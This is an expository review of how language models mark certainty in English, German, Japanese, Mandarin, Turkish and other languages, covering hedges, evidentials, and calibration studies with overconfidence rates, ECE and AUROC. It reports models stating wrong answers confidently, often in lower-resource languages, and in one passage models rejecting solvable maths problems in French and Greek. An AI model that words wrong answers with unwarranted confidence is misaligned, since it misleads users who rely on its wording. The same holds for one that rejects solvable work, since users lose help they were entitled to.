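# How language models express certainty in different languages

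## How languages mark certainty and the source of knowledge

Epistemic markers are words, phrases and grammatical forms that show how sure a speaker is of a claim, or how the speaker came to know it. English has "perhaps", "definitely", "I think" and "apparently". Other languages express some of this with particles or verb endings. Large language models learn these forms from their training text and use them in their answers. A reader who does not know the answer may rely on a "definitely" or a "maybe" to decide whether to look it up. Much of the research on whether such wording fits the facts deals with English, but other languages have different forms, and people use them more or less freely than English speakers do.

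A hedge is a marker that lowers the certainty a sentence expresses, and a booster is one that raises it. Gai and Wang (2022), in *Correlated metadiscourse and metacognition in writing research articles*, use the applied linguist Ken Hyland's definitions, in which hedges such as "might", "perhaps" and "about" "withhold commitment and open dialogue", while boosters such as "definitely" and "it is clear that" "emphasize certainty and close dialogue". Papers on language models often call hedges weakeners and boosters strengtheners. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) do so in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, and add a middle class for moderate phrases such as "It is most likely". A plain statement, such as "The answer is B", has no marker but still expresses certainty, because it presents the claim as fact.

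Epistemic modality is the expression of how likely or certain a claim is. "Must" is epistemic in "She must be home by now", where the speaker draws a conclusion, but not in "She must be home by ten", where the speaker lays down a rule. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) uses a formal version of this idea from the linguists Anastasia Giannakidou and Alda Mari. Let M be the set of ways the world could be, given what the speaker knows, and let p be the claim. If p is true in every member of M (∀w ∈ M: p(w)), the speaker's knowledge fully supports p, and the speaker can state it without qualification. If p is true in some members of M and false in others, the speaker can honestly say only that p might be true. A word like "probably" shows that the speaker leans towards p without ruling out that it is false.

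### Certainty, source and courtesy

A speaker can use the same form to express a degree of certainty, indicate a source of information, or soften a claim out of politeness. The examples below show the main forms in five languages.

| Language | Sentence | Word for word | Sense | Usual job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | The train might be late. | – | It is possible. | certainty |
| English | Apparently the train is late. | – | I heard so, or I gather so. | source |
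| German | Der Zug ist wohl verspätet. | the train is *wohl* late | The train is late, I suppose. | certainty |
| German | Sie sagt, der Zug sei verspätet. | she says, the train be-REPORTED late | She says the train is late. | source |
| Japanese | Densha wa okurete iru kamoshirenai. | train TOPIC running-late may | The train may be late. | certainty |
| Japanese | Densha wa okurete iru rashii. | train TOPIC running-late seems | The train is late, it seems, or so I hear. | source |
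| Japanese | Densha wa okurete iru to omou. | train TOPIC running-late that think | I think the train is late. | certainty or courtesy |
| Mandarin | Huǒchē kěnéng wǎndiǎn le. | train possibly late PARTICLE | The train may be late. | certainty |
| Turkish | Ahmet Ali'yi gördü. | Ahmet Ali-OBJECT see-PAST.DIRECT | Ahmet saw Ali (I witnessed it). | source |
| Turkish | Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş. | Ahmet Ali-OBJECT see-PAST.INDIRECT | Ahmet apparently saw Ali. | source |

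The source of a claim and the speaker's certainty about it often go together, because people tend to trust their own eyes over a rumour, but they are separate. A patient who repeats what her surgeon told her is passing on hearsay and may have no doubt about it, while a witness who saw a face for half a second at dusk has first-hand evidence and good reason to hesitate. German *sei* attributes a claim to somebody else and leaves open whether the speaker believes it. English "apparently" separates source and certainty less clearly, because it can indicate either a report or an inference and in many contexts also lets the speaker back away from the claim.

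Courtesy is harder to recognize because it is expressed in the same forms as doubt. A colleague who writes "I think there may be a slip in line 4" has usually found one. The standard explanation, which *Bridging corpus diagnostics and EAP pedagogy* applies to the spoken English of Chinese scholars, comes from politeness theory. People want to maintain a public self-image, or "face", and speakers soften contradictions because blunt ones threaten it. Scholars also use the same verbs ("think", "suggest", "seem") to fit a claim to the evidence for it, and the hearer cannot tell from the form alone which purpose the speaker has in mind. In Japanese, for example, *chigau to omoimasu*, "I think that is not so", can be a firm correction.

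The balance between these uses of hedges may differ by language. *We may conclude that*, a comparison of the closing sections of English and Chinese research articles, found that hedges in the Chinese articles mainly showed politeness, humility and deference, while writers in English more often used them to draw an inference or tone down a result. One Chinese author writes, in the study's translation, that "we may not dare to make haste judgments personally". A program that counts hedges would score that sentence as uncertain, though a Chinese reader may well take it as polite.

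### Optional words and compulsory endings

English speakers can add a word like "apparently" to show that they inferred something or heard it from someone else, but they don't have to. "Ahmet saw Ali" is a complete sentence that doesn't indicate how the speaker knows. In Turkish, a speaker making an ordinary statement about a finished event has to choose between two past-tense forms, such as *gördü* and *görmüş* for "saw". Grammars associate the ending *-di*, used in *gördü*, with direct evidence or firm commitment, and the ending *-miş* with inference and report. These labels are approximate, and linguists dispute whether *-di* marks direct evidence at all or is simply a past tense that hearers take as first-hand.

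A grammatical form that marks the source of information is called an evidential. By the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald's count of 2004, about a quarter of the world's languages have some system of this kind, and some systems are much finer than the Turkish one. Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, has four suffixes for a verb such as "burn". They separate a speaker who felt the burning, one who worked it out from the traces, one who heard about it from others, and one who knows it directly, probably from having seen it. (Gai and Wang, following Hyland, use "evidential" in another sense, for phrases such as "according to X" that point to the literature. Those are ordinary optional words.)

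Several familiar languages fall between English and Turkish. French newspapers put a verb in the conditional to show that they are passing on a report. *Il a reconnu sa culpabilité* means "he has admitted his guilt", while *il aurait reconnu sa culpabilité* means "he has reportedly admitted his guilt". This use is optional, and the conditional has other uses. The German press customarily uses the subjunctive *sei* ("is") for reported claims, but many speakers use the ordinary *ist* in conversation. Japanese has *rashii* ("apparently") and several related endings. The applied linguist Ohta also lists adverbs, set phrases and many sentence-final particles, where English relies on modal verbs and adverbs.

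In English, a past-tense verb with no added marker leaves open how the speaker learned of the event. A Turkish speaker who uses *-di* could have chosen *-miş*, which marks events known from report or inference. A hearer may therefore conclude that the speaker witnessed the event, even if the speaker didn't intend to suggest this. A language model has witnessed none of the past events it writes about, but in Turkish it still has to choose between the two endings.

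### What linguists report about speakers' habits

Habit governs how often speakers use the markers of certainty that their grammar provides. In Rathi and colleagues' summary of the comparative literature, speakers of English and French mostly choose moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure" and "I believe", speakers of Japanese use hedges as a baseline, and speakers of German and Mandarin use more boosters. They describe these differences as robust across speakers and domains, and use them as the norm for comparing models' output. The studies behind the summary vary widely in kind, and some support narrower claims.

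For Japanese, the works they cite include a dissertation on conversation, Lauwereyns (2000), *Hedges in Japanese Spoken Discourse*. In a later article, *Hedges in Japanese conversation*, Lauwereyns (2002) counted 26 hedges in the talk of 20 pairs of speakers. Younger people hedged more than older people, and women more than men. She had expected more hedging in casual speech but did not find it. Her list includes *tabun*, "probably", and *kana*, "I wonder", but also *toka*, "or something", and *nanka*, "like", which often have no bearing on whether a claim is true. She attributes hedging to social motives, such as self-protection and solidarity, as well as to lack of knowledge. She compared only groups of Japanese speakers, so her study does not show how much they differ from English speakers. Other cited works do compare the two languages. One, by Hiroko Itakura, is about hedged praise in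 book reviews, where courtesy towards the author matters a great deal.

The German evidence concerns hedges more than boosters. Kranich (2011), *To hedge or not to hedge*, compared popular science articles and found that English texts use markers such as "might", "could" and "perhaps" much more often than texts originally written in German. English writers favoured words for mere possibility, like "maybe", whereas German writers favoured words for high probability, like "probably". This is good evidence that German popular science sounds more certain, but it does not show that German writers use more boosters, because a writer who leaves out "perhaps" may put nothing in its place. The other work that Rathi and colleagues cite for German, Doupnik and Richter (2003), *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, found that American and German-speaking accountants differed significantly in how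 they understood the uncertainty terms in International Accounting Standards. It did not measure how often people use such terms.

For Mandarin, a direct count goes against the claim about boosters. Gai and Wang collected 150 quantitative economics articles published between 2014 and 2017: 50 in Chinese by Chinese scholars, 50 in English by Chinese scholars, and 50 in English by British or American scholars. They marked every hedge and booster by hand. The rates below, per 10,000 words, are theirs; the last column divides one rate by the other.

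| Articles | Hedges | Boosters | Hedges per booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, by Chinese scholars | 70.9 | 46.5 | 1.5 |
| English, by Chinese scholars | 165.8 | 107.7 | 1.5 |
| English, by British and American scholars | 198.2 | 122.7 | 1.6 |

The articles in Chinese contain fewer hedges than the English ones, which fits the stereotype of the more assertive Mandarin writer, but they also contain fewer boosters, and the ratio of hedges to boosters is nearly the same. Economists writing in Chinese apparently mark both doubt and confidence less often. The absolute rates should be read with some caution because Chinese is printed without spaces, so the rates depend on what one counts as a word. This does not affect the ratio. The gap between Chinese scholars writing in Chinese and Chinese scholars writing in English is also far wider than the gap between the two groups who write in English.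 The language, or the journals that publish in it, seems to matter more than the writer's origin.

Rathi and colleagues base their claim about Mandarin partly on Yang's *Exploring linguistic and cultural variations in the use of hedges* (2013), which compares the number of hedges in English and Chinese scientific articles. When Chinese writers do use boosters, they are not necessarily expressing personal confidence. *We may conclude that* found that Chinese authors used boosters to stress what is common knowledge about a finding, while English authors used them to play up the importance of their results.

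Whether Chinese or Anglophone writers hedge more can depend on the discipline. Chen and Zhang (2017), in *An intercultural analysis of the use of hedging*, found that Anglophone writers of applied linguistics hedged more in their English conclusions than Chinese writers did, although most individual types of hedge showed no significant difference. *A corpus-based comparison of stance markers in materials science research article abstracts* found that in materials science, writers whose first language was Chinese hedged more, mainly because they used more set phrases (185 against 83). *A contrastive study of hedging in English and Chinese academic spoken discourse* (2025) found that in academic talks, Mandarin speakers preferred speaker-oriented hedges and English speakers preferred audience-oriented ones, a difference that a total count of hedges would not show.

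These findings therefore apply most safely to particular genres. German popular science contains less hedging than English popular science, and economics articles contain less hedging in Chinese than in English. The counts do not show that German speakers in general use more boosters. These genres are also not much like the short replies to factual questions that most experiments on language models ask for. A model that hedges often in Japanese may be following Japanese habits, but the corpus studies give no figure for how much hedging such a reply should contain.

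### Calibration

A marker can sound natural in a language and still misstate how likely an answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely the confidence that a speaker or model expresses matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model marks 100 answers with "definitely" and 85 of them are right. "Definitely" implies that close to 100 are right, so it overstates the model's accuracy. The overconfidence rate, the share of answers with a booster such as "definitely" that are wrong, is 15 per cent.

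If the same model marks another 100 answers with "maybe" and 85 of these are also right, the choice of word doesn't help the reader. If only 40 are right, "definitely" still overstates the model's accuracy, but the reader can tell which group of answers is more reliable. This second property is called discrimination, and it is how well expressed confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A model can have calibration without discrimination, or discrimination without calibration. For example, a model that gets 70 per cent of its answers right and says "I am 70 per cent sure" every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

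The arithmetic is simple when a model gives percentages, but when it uses words, someone first has to decide how strong each expression is, and native or fluent speakers do not fully agree. Rathi and colleagues had three people per language rate expressions produced by OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 7, and treated 1 and 2 as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 and 7 as strong. On a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the raters reached 0.45 for English, 0.37 for Japanese and 0.26 for Mandarin. They disagreed most over the border between moderate and strong, which determines which wrong answers count towards the overconfidence rate.

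Politeness also makes calibration hard to measure, and better ratings of hedging phrases cannot solve this. Suppose a model ends 100 Japanese answers with *to omou* ("I think") and 95 of them are right. If the phrase expresses doubt, the model is underconfident. If the phrase is there for politeness, it doesn't indicate how likely the answer is to be right, so it can't be used to judge calibration.

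## How often models hedge in each language, and whether the hedges match their errors

Two studies have recorded how language models word their answers in several languages and compared the wording with the number of errors. In 2023, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 trivia questions in six languages without telling it how to word its answers. The model hardly ever hedged. Rathi and colleagues later told three models to put a marker in every answer, which produced enough hedges and boosters to check whether hedges go with wrong answers and boosters with right ones. Their task was also less like what users ordinarily see.

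### GPT-3.5 with free wording

*Confidently Wrong* (Krause, Tufa and colleagues, 2023) tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, on 1,000 questions drawn at random from an English trivia collection and on Google Translate versions of them in Amharic, Dutch, German, Hindi and Spanish. The model had to answer from what it had learned in training. A native speaker of each language corrected the translated questions where necessary, then labelled each answer for correctness and confidence. The main confidence labels were for confident answers, answers that expressed uncertainty, and admissions of not knowing. Other labels covered answers that were unintelligible, missed the question, or broke off before reaching the point.

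An answer could count as confident without a booster such as "definitely", so "It was Neptune" and "It was definitely Neptune" would both count. The figures below therefore show how rarely the model hedged, not how often it used boosters. The last column is the share of confident answers minus the share of correct ones.

| Language | Right (%) | Confident (%) | Uncertain (%) | Confident minus right (points) |
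|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.1 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 16 |
| German | 77.7 | 99.0 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Dutch | 73.6 | 99.3 | 0.5 | 26 |
| Spanish | 70.0 | 97.9 | 0 | 28 |
| Hindi | 13.0 | 100 | 0 | 87 |
| Amharic | 0.5 | 27.8 | 0 | 27 |

Accuracy was 70 points lower in Hindi than in English, but the share of confident answers was slightly higher, at 100 per cent compared with 99. No answer in any language was labelled as "not knowing". In one example, the model wrongly said that no planet lies between Uranus and Pluto (Neptune does), and only its Spanish answer was correct.

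The shares in the table amount to about ten hedged answers in English, six in German and five in Dutch. These are too few to tell whether hedges fall on wrong answers more often than on right ones, but they do show that wrong answers rarely came with a hedge. In English, about 170 answers were wrong, and at most ten of those were hedged. In Hindi, about 870 were wrong, and none of those were hedged.

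The model's internal probabilities contained some information about correctness that its wording lacked. Krause and colleagues scored each answer using the probabilities the model had assigned to the answer's words. The score correlated weakly to moderately with correctness in every language except Hindi, from 0.23 in English to 0.40 in Amharic, though the Amharic figure is based on fewer than ten right answers. The score correlated with expressed confidence only in Dutch (0.10) and Spanish (0.25). The Spanish correlation cannot reflect hedging, because the only Spanish answers not labeled confident were ones that ended too early.

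Some of the model's errors on the Hindi questions came from trouble with the language rather than a lack of knowledge. It replied in English to 19 per cent of the questions, and 44 per cent of those replies were right. Its answers in Hindi were fluent and unhedged, but only about 5 per cent of them were right. The model may have switched to English on easier questions, so the gap does not prove that it knew the answers to the rest.

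Few of the Amharic answers were confident because the annotator found 72 per cent of them unintelligible, not because the model was cautious. The model produced some real Amharic words but seldom a meaningful sentence, and the few answers that counted as right contained the correct name in English. Amharic is missing from OpenAI's published list of languages in the training data of GPT-3, the model's predecessor, while the other five languages are on it. A reader can see that a garbled answer is useless, but the remaining 28 per cent were readable and confident, and almost all of them were wrong.

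Only one person labelled the answers in each language, so the study has no measure of agreement between annotators. Krause and colleagues partially checked the correctness labels by having a program search each answer for the accepted names, which gave 81 per cent right in English, 69 per cent in German and 15 per cent in Hindi. The German figure is nine points lower than the annotator's, but the large gap between Hindi and the European languages remains. The confidence labels have no such check. A second annotator might have found a few more mild hedges, which would matter for comparing English with German, but could hardly have brought the 99 per cent figure in line with the error rate.

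### Three models with a compulsory marker

Rathi and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. They started from a machine-translated Japanese version that people had checked by hand, and translated the same 7,494 questions into French, German and Mandarin with Google Translate. They tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and two open models that Meta released in July 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). Llama 3.1 officially supports French and German but not Japanese or Mandarin. The researchers collected GPT-4o's answers in September 2024, except for the Mandarin ones, which they added in February 2025.

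The natural markers came from ten crowdworkers per language, who wrote down five expressions of certainty and five of uncertainty. The ten most common were kept. The English ones include "It's definitely", "I have no doubt that it is", "It might be" and "I don't know if it's". Each prompt contained ten worked examples, half expressing certainty and half uncertainty, followed by a new question. In the examples, a comment such as "It might be B" follows the answer letter, so the model had already chosen its answer when it produced the marker. Three prompts with different example questions gave 22,482 answers per model in each language.

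The examples showed the models what markers look like but not when to use each one. In the English prompt, the hedge "There is a possibility that it is D" accompanies the correct statement that the Molotov–Ribbentrop Pact opened the way to an invasion of Poland. A model that only copied the pattern would hedge half its answers, whether or not they were correct.

Three raters per language then sorted GPT-4o's expressions into hedges, moderate phrases and boosters. Rathi and colleagues had chosen them from 15 candidates per language, partly for how closely their labels matched the researchers' own on a trial set. Agreement between raters was still only fair to moderate in every language. It was highest in English and lowest in Mandarin, with French at 0.44 and German at 0.38. The researchers dropped expressions that GPT-4o had used only once, and about 5 per cent of the answers because no two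 raters agreed. For the Llama models, they trained classifiers to imitate the individual raters and combined the classifiers' votes. The classifiers matched human labels in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for a human rater.

GPT-4o's choice of markers varied widely by language. Hedges made up 59 per cent of its markers in Japanese, but only 9 per cent in French and 4 per cent in English. Boosters made up 42 per cent in English, 53 per cent in German and 80 per cent in Mandarin. Every prompt had the same balance of certain and uncertain examples, so that balance cannot explain the differences. Rathi and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the models follow the habits of each language's speakers, but the evidence for those habits is uneven, especially for Mandarin.

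Part of the contrast in hedge counts comes from how raters in each language classified similar phrases. GPT-4o's most frequent hedges in Japanese include *X da to omou*, "I think it is X", but the raters for French and German classified the equivalent phrases, *je pense que c'est X* and *ich denke, dass es X ist*, as moderate. German *es ist wahrscheinlich X* counted as a hedge, while English "It is likely X" counted as moderate. These judgements may be correct for each language, because a phrase can be weaker in one language than its dictionary equivalent is in another. The Japanese figure depends especially on the raters' judgement, since *to omou* is also an ordinary way of being polite.

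### Wrong answers with a booster

GPT-4o's overconfidence rate, the share of its answers with a booster that were wrong, was 11 per cent in English, 15 per cent in German and Japanese, 16 per cent in French and about 18 per cent in Mandarin. Rathi and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is worse outside English.

How often a reader meets a confident mistake depends on both the overconfidence rate and how many answers carry a booster. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all marked answers that are both boosted and wrong. That share is about 5 per cent in English (0.42 × 0.113), 8 per cent in German and 14 per cent in Mandarin. In Japanese it is at most about 6 per cent, since boosters made up no more than 41 per cent of the markers. A reader of the Mandarin answers would therefore have met a confident mistake more than twice as often as a reader of the Japanese answers, although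 the two overconfidence rates are only three points apart.

A model can have a high overconfidence rate because it uses boosters such as "definitely" indiscriminately, or because it uses them as selectively as in English but gets more answers wrong in the other language. Rathi and colleagues do not separate these two causes, but their figures allow a rough attempt. If boosters are informative, boosted answers should be wrong less often than the model's answers overall. Subtracting the overconfidence rate from the overall error rate gives the size of that difference.

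This comparison requires the two rates to come from comparable answers, and they may not. The paper reports accuracy as an average over three trials with ten examples each, which matches the design of the marker experiment, but calls it "baseline" accuracy, so it may include every answer or come from separate runs. The overconfidence rates exclude answers in which the model failed to follow the format and produce a marker, which was most of GPT-4o's answers in English and Mandarin. The table includes the share of runs that produced a marker because the comparison is most reliable where that share is high. The last column shows the result of the subtraction, and a positive number means that boosted answers were more accurate than average.

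| Model | Language | Runs with a marker (%) | All answers wrong (%) | Boosted answers wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 29.2 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | French | 88.8 | 23.7 | 16.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | German | 54.8 | 22.2 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | Japanese | 76.7 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | Mandarin | 23.4 | 24.3 | about 18 | about 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | English | 99.3 | 33.3 | 35.6 | −2.3 |
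| Llama 3.1 70B | French | 68.7 | 42.5 | 42.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | German | 99.4 | 65.5 | 66.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Japanese | 99.2 | 54.1 | 53.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 99.6 | 40.6 | 38.0 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | French | 57.4 | 62.8 | 62.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 99.7 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Japanese | 99.8 | 68.7 | 69.6 | −0.9 |

For GPT-4o the difference is between 6 and 8 points in every language. Its boosted answers were wrong more often in French than in English by 4.7 points, but its overall error rate was also 4.6 points higher. In Mandarin its overconfidence rate is nearly 7 points higher than in English, and the higher overall error rate accounts for 5 of those points. By this measure, most of the gap between languages reflects lower accuracy, and GPT-4o's boosters were about as informative in Japanese as in English.

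The difference in error rates varies more between languages when measured as a proportion. Answers with a booster had an error rate 41 per cent below average in English, 35 per cent below in Japanese, 33 per cent in French, 30 per cent in German and roughly 26 per cent in Mandarin. If the error rate for GPT-4o's answers with boosters had been 41 per cent below average in every language, lower accuracy would explain only about half of the gaps. There is no strong reason to prefer proportions or absolute differences here, so it is fair to conclude that lower accuracy explains between half and nearly all of the extra overconfidence outside English.

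For the Llama models, boosters gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct. Llama 70B was wrong in 33 per cent of all its English answers and in 36 per cent of those with a booster. In German, both figures were 66 per cent. Nearly all of its English, German and Japanese runs produced a marker, so the dropped answers cannot distort these comparisons much. Rathi and colleagues reached the same result another way, finding no significant difference in either Llama model's accuracy between hedged, moderate and boosted answers.

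The Llama models' German error rates of 66 and 77 per cent are a poor guide to how much the models knew, because something probably went wrong in the German prompts or in the reading of the answers. Llama 8B got 23 per cent of the German questions right, while blind guessing among four options would get 25 per cent. Both models also did worse in German than in Japanese or Mandarin, even though Meta supports German and not the other two.

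### How far the GPT-4o comparison holds

A little algebra suggests that the 6 to 8 points for GPT-4o are too generous. Let *b* be the share of answers with a booster, *o* the share of those that are wrong, *n* the share of the other answers that are wrong, and *e* the overall error rate. Then

e = b·o + (1 − b)·n, and therefore n − o = (e − o) / (1 − b).

Boosted answers differ more from the rest than from the average, particularly where boosters are common. The difference from the rest is 7.8 / 0.58, or about 13 points, in English, about 14 in German, and about 30 in Mandarin. Rathi and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only "slightly more accurate" when it used boosters, which does not fit gaps of that size. The most likely explanation is that answers with a marker were more accurate than GPT-4o's answers in general. Some of the apparent value of the boosters would then come from the questions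 on which GPT-4o used any marker at all.

This affects some languages more than others. In French, 89 per cent of the runs produced a marker, so the dropped answers could shift the result by only a point or two unless they were very unusual. The English result rests on 29 per cent of the runs and the Mandarin result on 23 per cent, and the Mandarin overconfidence rate is also rounded. The uncertainty in the English figure carries over to any comparison between English and another language. Publishing the accuracy of the marked answers alone, by language, would settle the matter, and the researchers' data should contain it.

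Translation can also cause errors that have little to do with what a model knows, because a mistranslated option can turn a right answer into a wrong one. People checked the Japanese questions, but the French, German and Mandarin ones came straight from Google Translate. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 open models' scores on the same test items translated by people and by a language model. The models scored higher on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of test and language, and on one test of logical inference their accuracy rose from 81 to 87 per cent. The choice of translator can therefore noticeably change a gap of three to five points between English and another language, such as GPT-4o's.

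### Compulsory markers and ordinary answers

GPT-4o often failed to produce a marker even when given ten examples. Some of these failures may have been formatting errors, but the low success rate in English is consistent with Rathi and colleagues' claim that models rarely put their confidence into words unless a prompt asks for it. Their experiment therefore shows which marker a model selects when it has to select one, but not how often a user who asks an ordinary question in Japanese will read "I think".

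In ordinary use, plain statements matter more than boosted ones. Krause and colleagues found almost only plain statements, and in Rathi and colleagues' reader experiment, people relied on plain statements even more than on boosted ones. If a model never hedges, the error rate of its unhedged answers is its overall error rate, and any difference in that rate between languages is a difference in accuracy. GPT-3.5 came close to never hedging, and its plain and confident answers were wrong about 17 per cent of the time in English and 87 per cent in Hindi.

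More recent models hedge without being prompted to, but not reliably. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 25 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for unhedged ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, a reader who picked the more confidently worded one, guessing when they were equally confident, would pick the right answer 56 per cent of the time. Some questions left out information needed for a correct answer, and only 6 per cent of the answers to those questions stated an assumption or pointed out the gap first. Because these results pool the answers, they don't show whether hedges are more useful in some languages than in others.

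How much doubt a model expresses also depends on how researchers ask for its answer. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, short English stories in which the evidence either settles a question or leaves it open. For example, if a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and not in the white one, the model should say that it might be in the blue one. On the same open cases, the model claimed certainty 14 per cent of the time when it supplied the verb in a sentence the researchers had begun, 27 per cent when they offered "I don't know" as an answer, and 80 per cent when they asked for a score from 1 to 5. Rathi and colleagues' percentages likewise come from a particular format, and another format might have changed them by tens of percentage points.

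A prompt that invites doubt can also have different effects in different languages. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested in English, French and Greek whether models point out when a mathematical problem has no solution. With a standard prompt, only two versions of Qwen3 abstained at a substantial rate, about 25 per cent. A prompt designed to make the models aware that a problem might be unsolvable raised the rate sharply for all of them. Gemma-4-31B and the Qwen3 models then caught unsolvable problems about equally often in the three languages, but they rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek. Two small models that developers had adapted to one language, French-Alpaca-8B and Llama-Krikri-8B, abstained most in that language, but they also rejected many solvable problems. The extra doubt in French and Greek was therefore less accurate than the doubt in English, which abstention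 rates alone would not show.

### Tests on models of 2026

No published study seems to have repeated either experiment on the leading models of 2026. Several papers from this year come close, but each lacks something essential.

In the broadest study, *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) put 600 questions about personal conflicts, such as those at work or in the family, to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in 13 languages. They translated the answers into English and counted tentative words with a dictionary-based program. Advice in the other languages was less tentative than advice in English, by 0.21 standardised units on average. The difference was largest for the East Asian group of Japanese, Korean and Chinese (0.32) and smallest for the Germanic languages (0.11).

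This hardly contradicts GPT-4o's behaviour in Japanese, though it looks like the opposite. The East Asian figure combines Japanese with Chinese, for which Rathi and colleagues found the fewest hedges. Translating the Japanese answers into English may also remove some hedges, and the program counts only those that remain. Advice about a difficult colleague has no answer key, so the study cannot show whether the tentative answers were worse. It shows most clearly that models differ, so a pattern found in one model, including GPT-4o, may not hold for another. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.53 units less tentative in other languages than in English, GPT-5.5 was 0.33 units less tentative and GPT-4o 0.15, while two of Google's Gemma 4 models were very slightly more tentative.

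Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve questions in English and five other European languages, three times each. Her measures include hedge density, but her main findings mostly concern other things, such as answer length and choice of examples. One that does bear on doubt comes from the question "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?", which leaves "they" unidentified. In German, the model asked for clarification before giving advice in all three runs. Baluta first reports that the Spanish answers went straight to advice, but later that they also asked for context. With three answers per language and one assessor, the contrast is at most a reason for further study.

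*HealMed* (2026) offers a larger sample for refusals. It counted how often models declined to answer open medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 16 times in 3,600 answers (0.44 per cent), and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused twice and Google's Gemini-3-Flash never did. An answer counted as a refusal only if it had no useful content, so these figures exclude answers that were heavily hedged but still useful. Outright refusals are still very rare in all nine languages, much as GPT-3.5 never admitted ignorance in 2023.

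The accuracy gap between English and other languages, which explains much of GPT-4o's extra overconfidence, has become small in some newer models, at least for widely used languages. The 25 models that Du and colleagues tested were 1.7 points less accurate in German than in English, 1.8 in French and 2.2 in Chinese, but 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. Their numerical confidence fell by only about half as much as their accuracy. These models choose among given options and return a probability, so they have no hedges to count. If chat models have similar accuracy gaps, and if their boosters are about as informative as GPT-4o's, the overconfidence rate in French or German should be close to the English one. The larger differences would be in languages like Swahili and Tamil, which neither Krause and colleagues nor Rathi and colleagues included.

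## Confidence scores when question, answer and prompt are in different languages

In 2023, GPT-3.5's wording gave readers almost no warning of its errors, but in most of the languages tested, it assigned somewhat higher probabilities to its own words when it was right. A model may therefore hold information about its reliability that its wording doesn't convey. To test this, researchers obtain a numerical confidence score for each answer and compare the scores with the answer key. Outside English, such scores usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though studies disagree on whether they do so as well as in English. The level of the scores is less dependable, since a score of 0.8 may correspond to 80 per cent right answers in one language and 50 per cent in another.

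### Where a score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to state, as a percentage, how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any chat model that follows the instruction.

A researcher can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it answers, and count how often the answers agree. If 16 of 20 answers name the same city, the score is 0.8. The drawback is that the model has to generate 20 answers instead of one. *MlingConf* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves this method out of its five-language comparison for that reason, so its results do not show how well the method works outside English.

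P(True) is the probability the model gives to its own answer being true. The model first answers the question. A second prompt, the verifier prompt, then shows it the question with its answer and asks whether the answer is correct, "True" or "False". The researcher reads the model's raw scores for these two words as the next word of its reply. If *t* is the score for "True" and *f* the score for "False", then

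P(True) = eᵗ / (eᵗ + eᶠ).

When *t* is 2 higher than *f*, P(True) is 0.88. The method needs access to the model's raw scores.

Many studies also use the probability of the answer itself, usually averaged over its words (as a geometric mean) so that long answers do not score lower just for being long.

### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from the share of right answers. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by score, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

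ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |a_b − c_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *n* the total number of answers, *a_b* the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and *c_b* their average confidence score. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. The formula ignores whether *a_b* or *c_b* is larger, so underconfidence and overconfidence can give the same ECE.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

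A model can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE. Suppose it gives only two scores:

| Score | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.20 − 0.85| = 0.40, which is very poor. But 80 per cent of the right answers have the higher score, 0.95, and 80 per cent of the wrong ones have the lower score, 0.85. A right answer therefore outranks a wrong one in 64 per cent of pairs and ties with it in 32 per cent, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.80. A score of 0.85 would badly mislead a user who took it at face value, but it would be useful to one who had learned that it means "probably wrong". Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.85 with 0.20 reduces the ECE to 0 without changing the AUROC.

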